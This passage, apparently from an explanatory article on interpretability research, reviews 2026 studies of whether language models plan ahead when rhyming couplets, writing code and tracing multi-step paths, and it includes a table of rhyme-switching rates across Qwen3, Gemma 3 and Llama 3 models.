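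The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. Python counts from 0, so the code needed the number 1 to refer to that item. Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, eight tokens before the number. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

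Researchers examined 60 programming tasks that the instruction-trained model could solve and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, leaving the rest unclassified. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It sometimes planned towards the wrong result. In one task, it represented both a correct and an incorrect formula, and suppressing the incorrect one led it to the right answer. Instruction training therefore improved the model's plans without making the model larger, although the planning tasks may also have been harder.

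Nainani and colleagues' test is less strict than Hanna and Ameisen's in one respect, since the words in between must change but need not prepare for the later word. This may be one reason Nainani and colleagues found planning in such a small model. The tasks also differ, and a model may learn to plan in one kind of text before another.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three model families on couplets. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, and this signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. They then took a poem whose first line ended in, for example, "fright" and replaced the model's state with its state from the same poem with "fear" at the end of that line. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme after a replacement at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

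| Model | Parameters, in billions | Switched after change at last word, % | Switched after change at line break, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 59 | 2 |
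| Llama 3 | 3 | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 2 |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on information at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could decode the rhyme there, but replacing the information had almost no effect. Judging by decoding alone, planning at the line break would have seemed to grow with size in every family.

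The figures for the last word of the first line are not evidence of planning by themselves. A model that chooses a rhyme only at the end of the second line also has to use that word, so changing it would change the rhyme whether or not the model plans ahead. The low figures for the line break don't rule out planning, since a model could store its plan somewhere else.

In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% they got by replacing the whole internal state in the most effective layer. These figures are rough because they used only five pairs of poems, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be chance.

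Maar, Paperno and colleagues report planning in much smaller models in *What's the Plan?* (2026), a different paper from the 2024 one with the same main title. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, then added that difference to the model's internal state at the end of a new first line. This changed the second line's rhyme and the words leading up to it.

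The researchers also took second lines that models had written, removed the last word and had the model complete each line without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so something in the rest of the line must have pointed towards that rhyme. In a separate test with questions, steering a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also changed the article from "an" to "a" before the answer appeared.

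Maar and colleagues conclude that models with 1 billion or more parameters plan, though small models do so more weakly. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets even at 14 billion. The two results may be compatible, because a model could pass Maar and colleagues' test by committing to a rhyme only two or three words before the end of the line. Maar and colleagues' result for "a" and "an" also fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that strengthening a representation can reveal a mechanism that a model doesn't use reliably on its own.

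The studies agree more closely about the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui did not find the effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models they tested, which have more than three times and about eight times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B. Size alone therefore can't explain which models use the line break. Architecture or training must matter too, but nobody has identified the relevant difference.

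In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the effect in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole internal state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding a feature for a particular word at the line break usually made the model begin the next line with that word and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it.

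### From one word to a sequence of steps

Preparing for a word like "accountant" or "rabbit" is far simpler than planning a sequence of actions. The model has to represent one later word and choose a few words that suit it. To plan how to get a sponge from a locked cupboard, it would have to represent several later actions and how each changes what is possible next.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps models can work out without writing any of them down. In its puzzle, several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model sees all the connections in random order, along with a destination at the end of one path, and must name the first point after the start on that path. Nothing near the start reveals which path is right, so the model has to trace the connections.

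A tiny model with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve puzzles that required three steps. After training on the task, GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved five-step puzzles, and GPT-5.4 reached seven steps with worked examples and its reasoning turned off. An enormous increase in size added only a few steps, and even these limits are generous, since a model only had to do detectably better than guessing. But models trained to write out each step could solve puzzles with 20 steps, the most anyone tried.

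Models that produce long plans can write down intermediate steps and build on them, so they don't need to hold the whole plan internally. Finding little latent planning in couplets and finding success with "an" are therefore equally weak evidence about whether a model can break down an instruction.

Most of the models in these studies are also small by 2026 standards. Tracing features requires access to a model's internal state and a second network trained to interpret it, and Hanna and Ameisen note that few such networks are publicly available for large models. The work on Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a company can study its own larger models in a similar way, but it examined planning in a couplet rather than in a sequence of actions.

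None of these studies tested a household instruction, but researchers could use the same method on one. For example, they could ask a model to direct a robot to clean up a spill, look for a representation of the sponge before the model writes its first step, and replace it with one of a mop. If the model then sent the robot to the broom cupboard instead of the sink, its plan for a later action would have shaped an earlier one.
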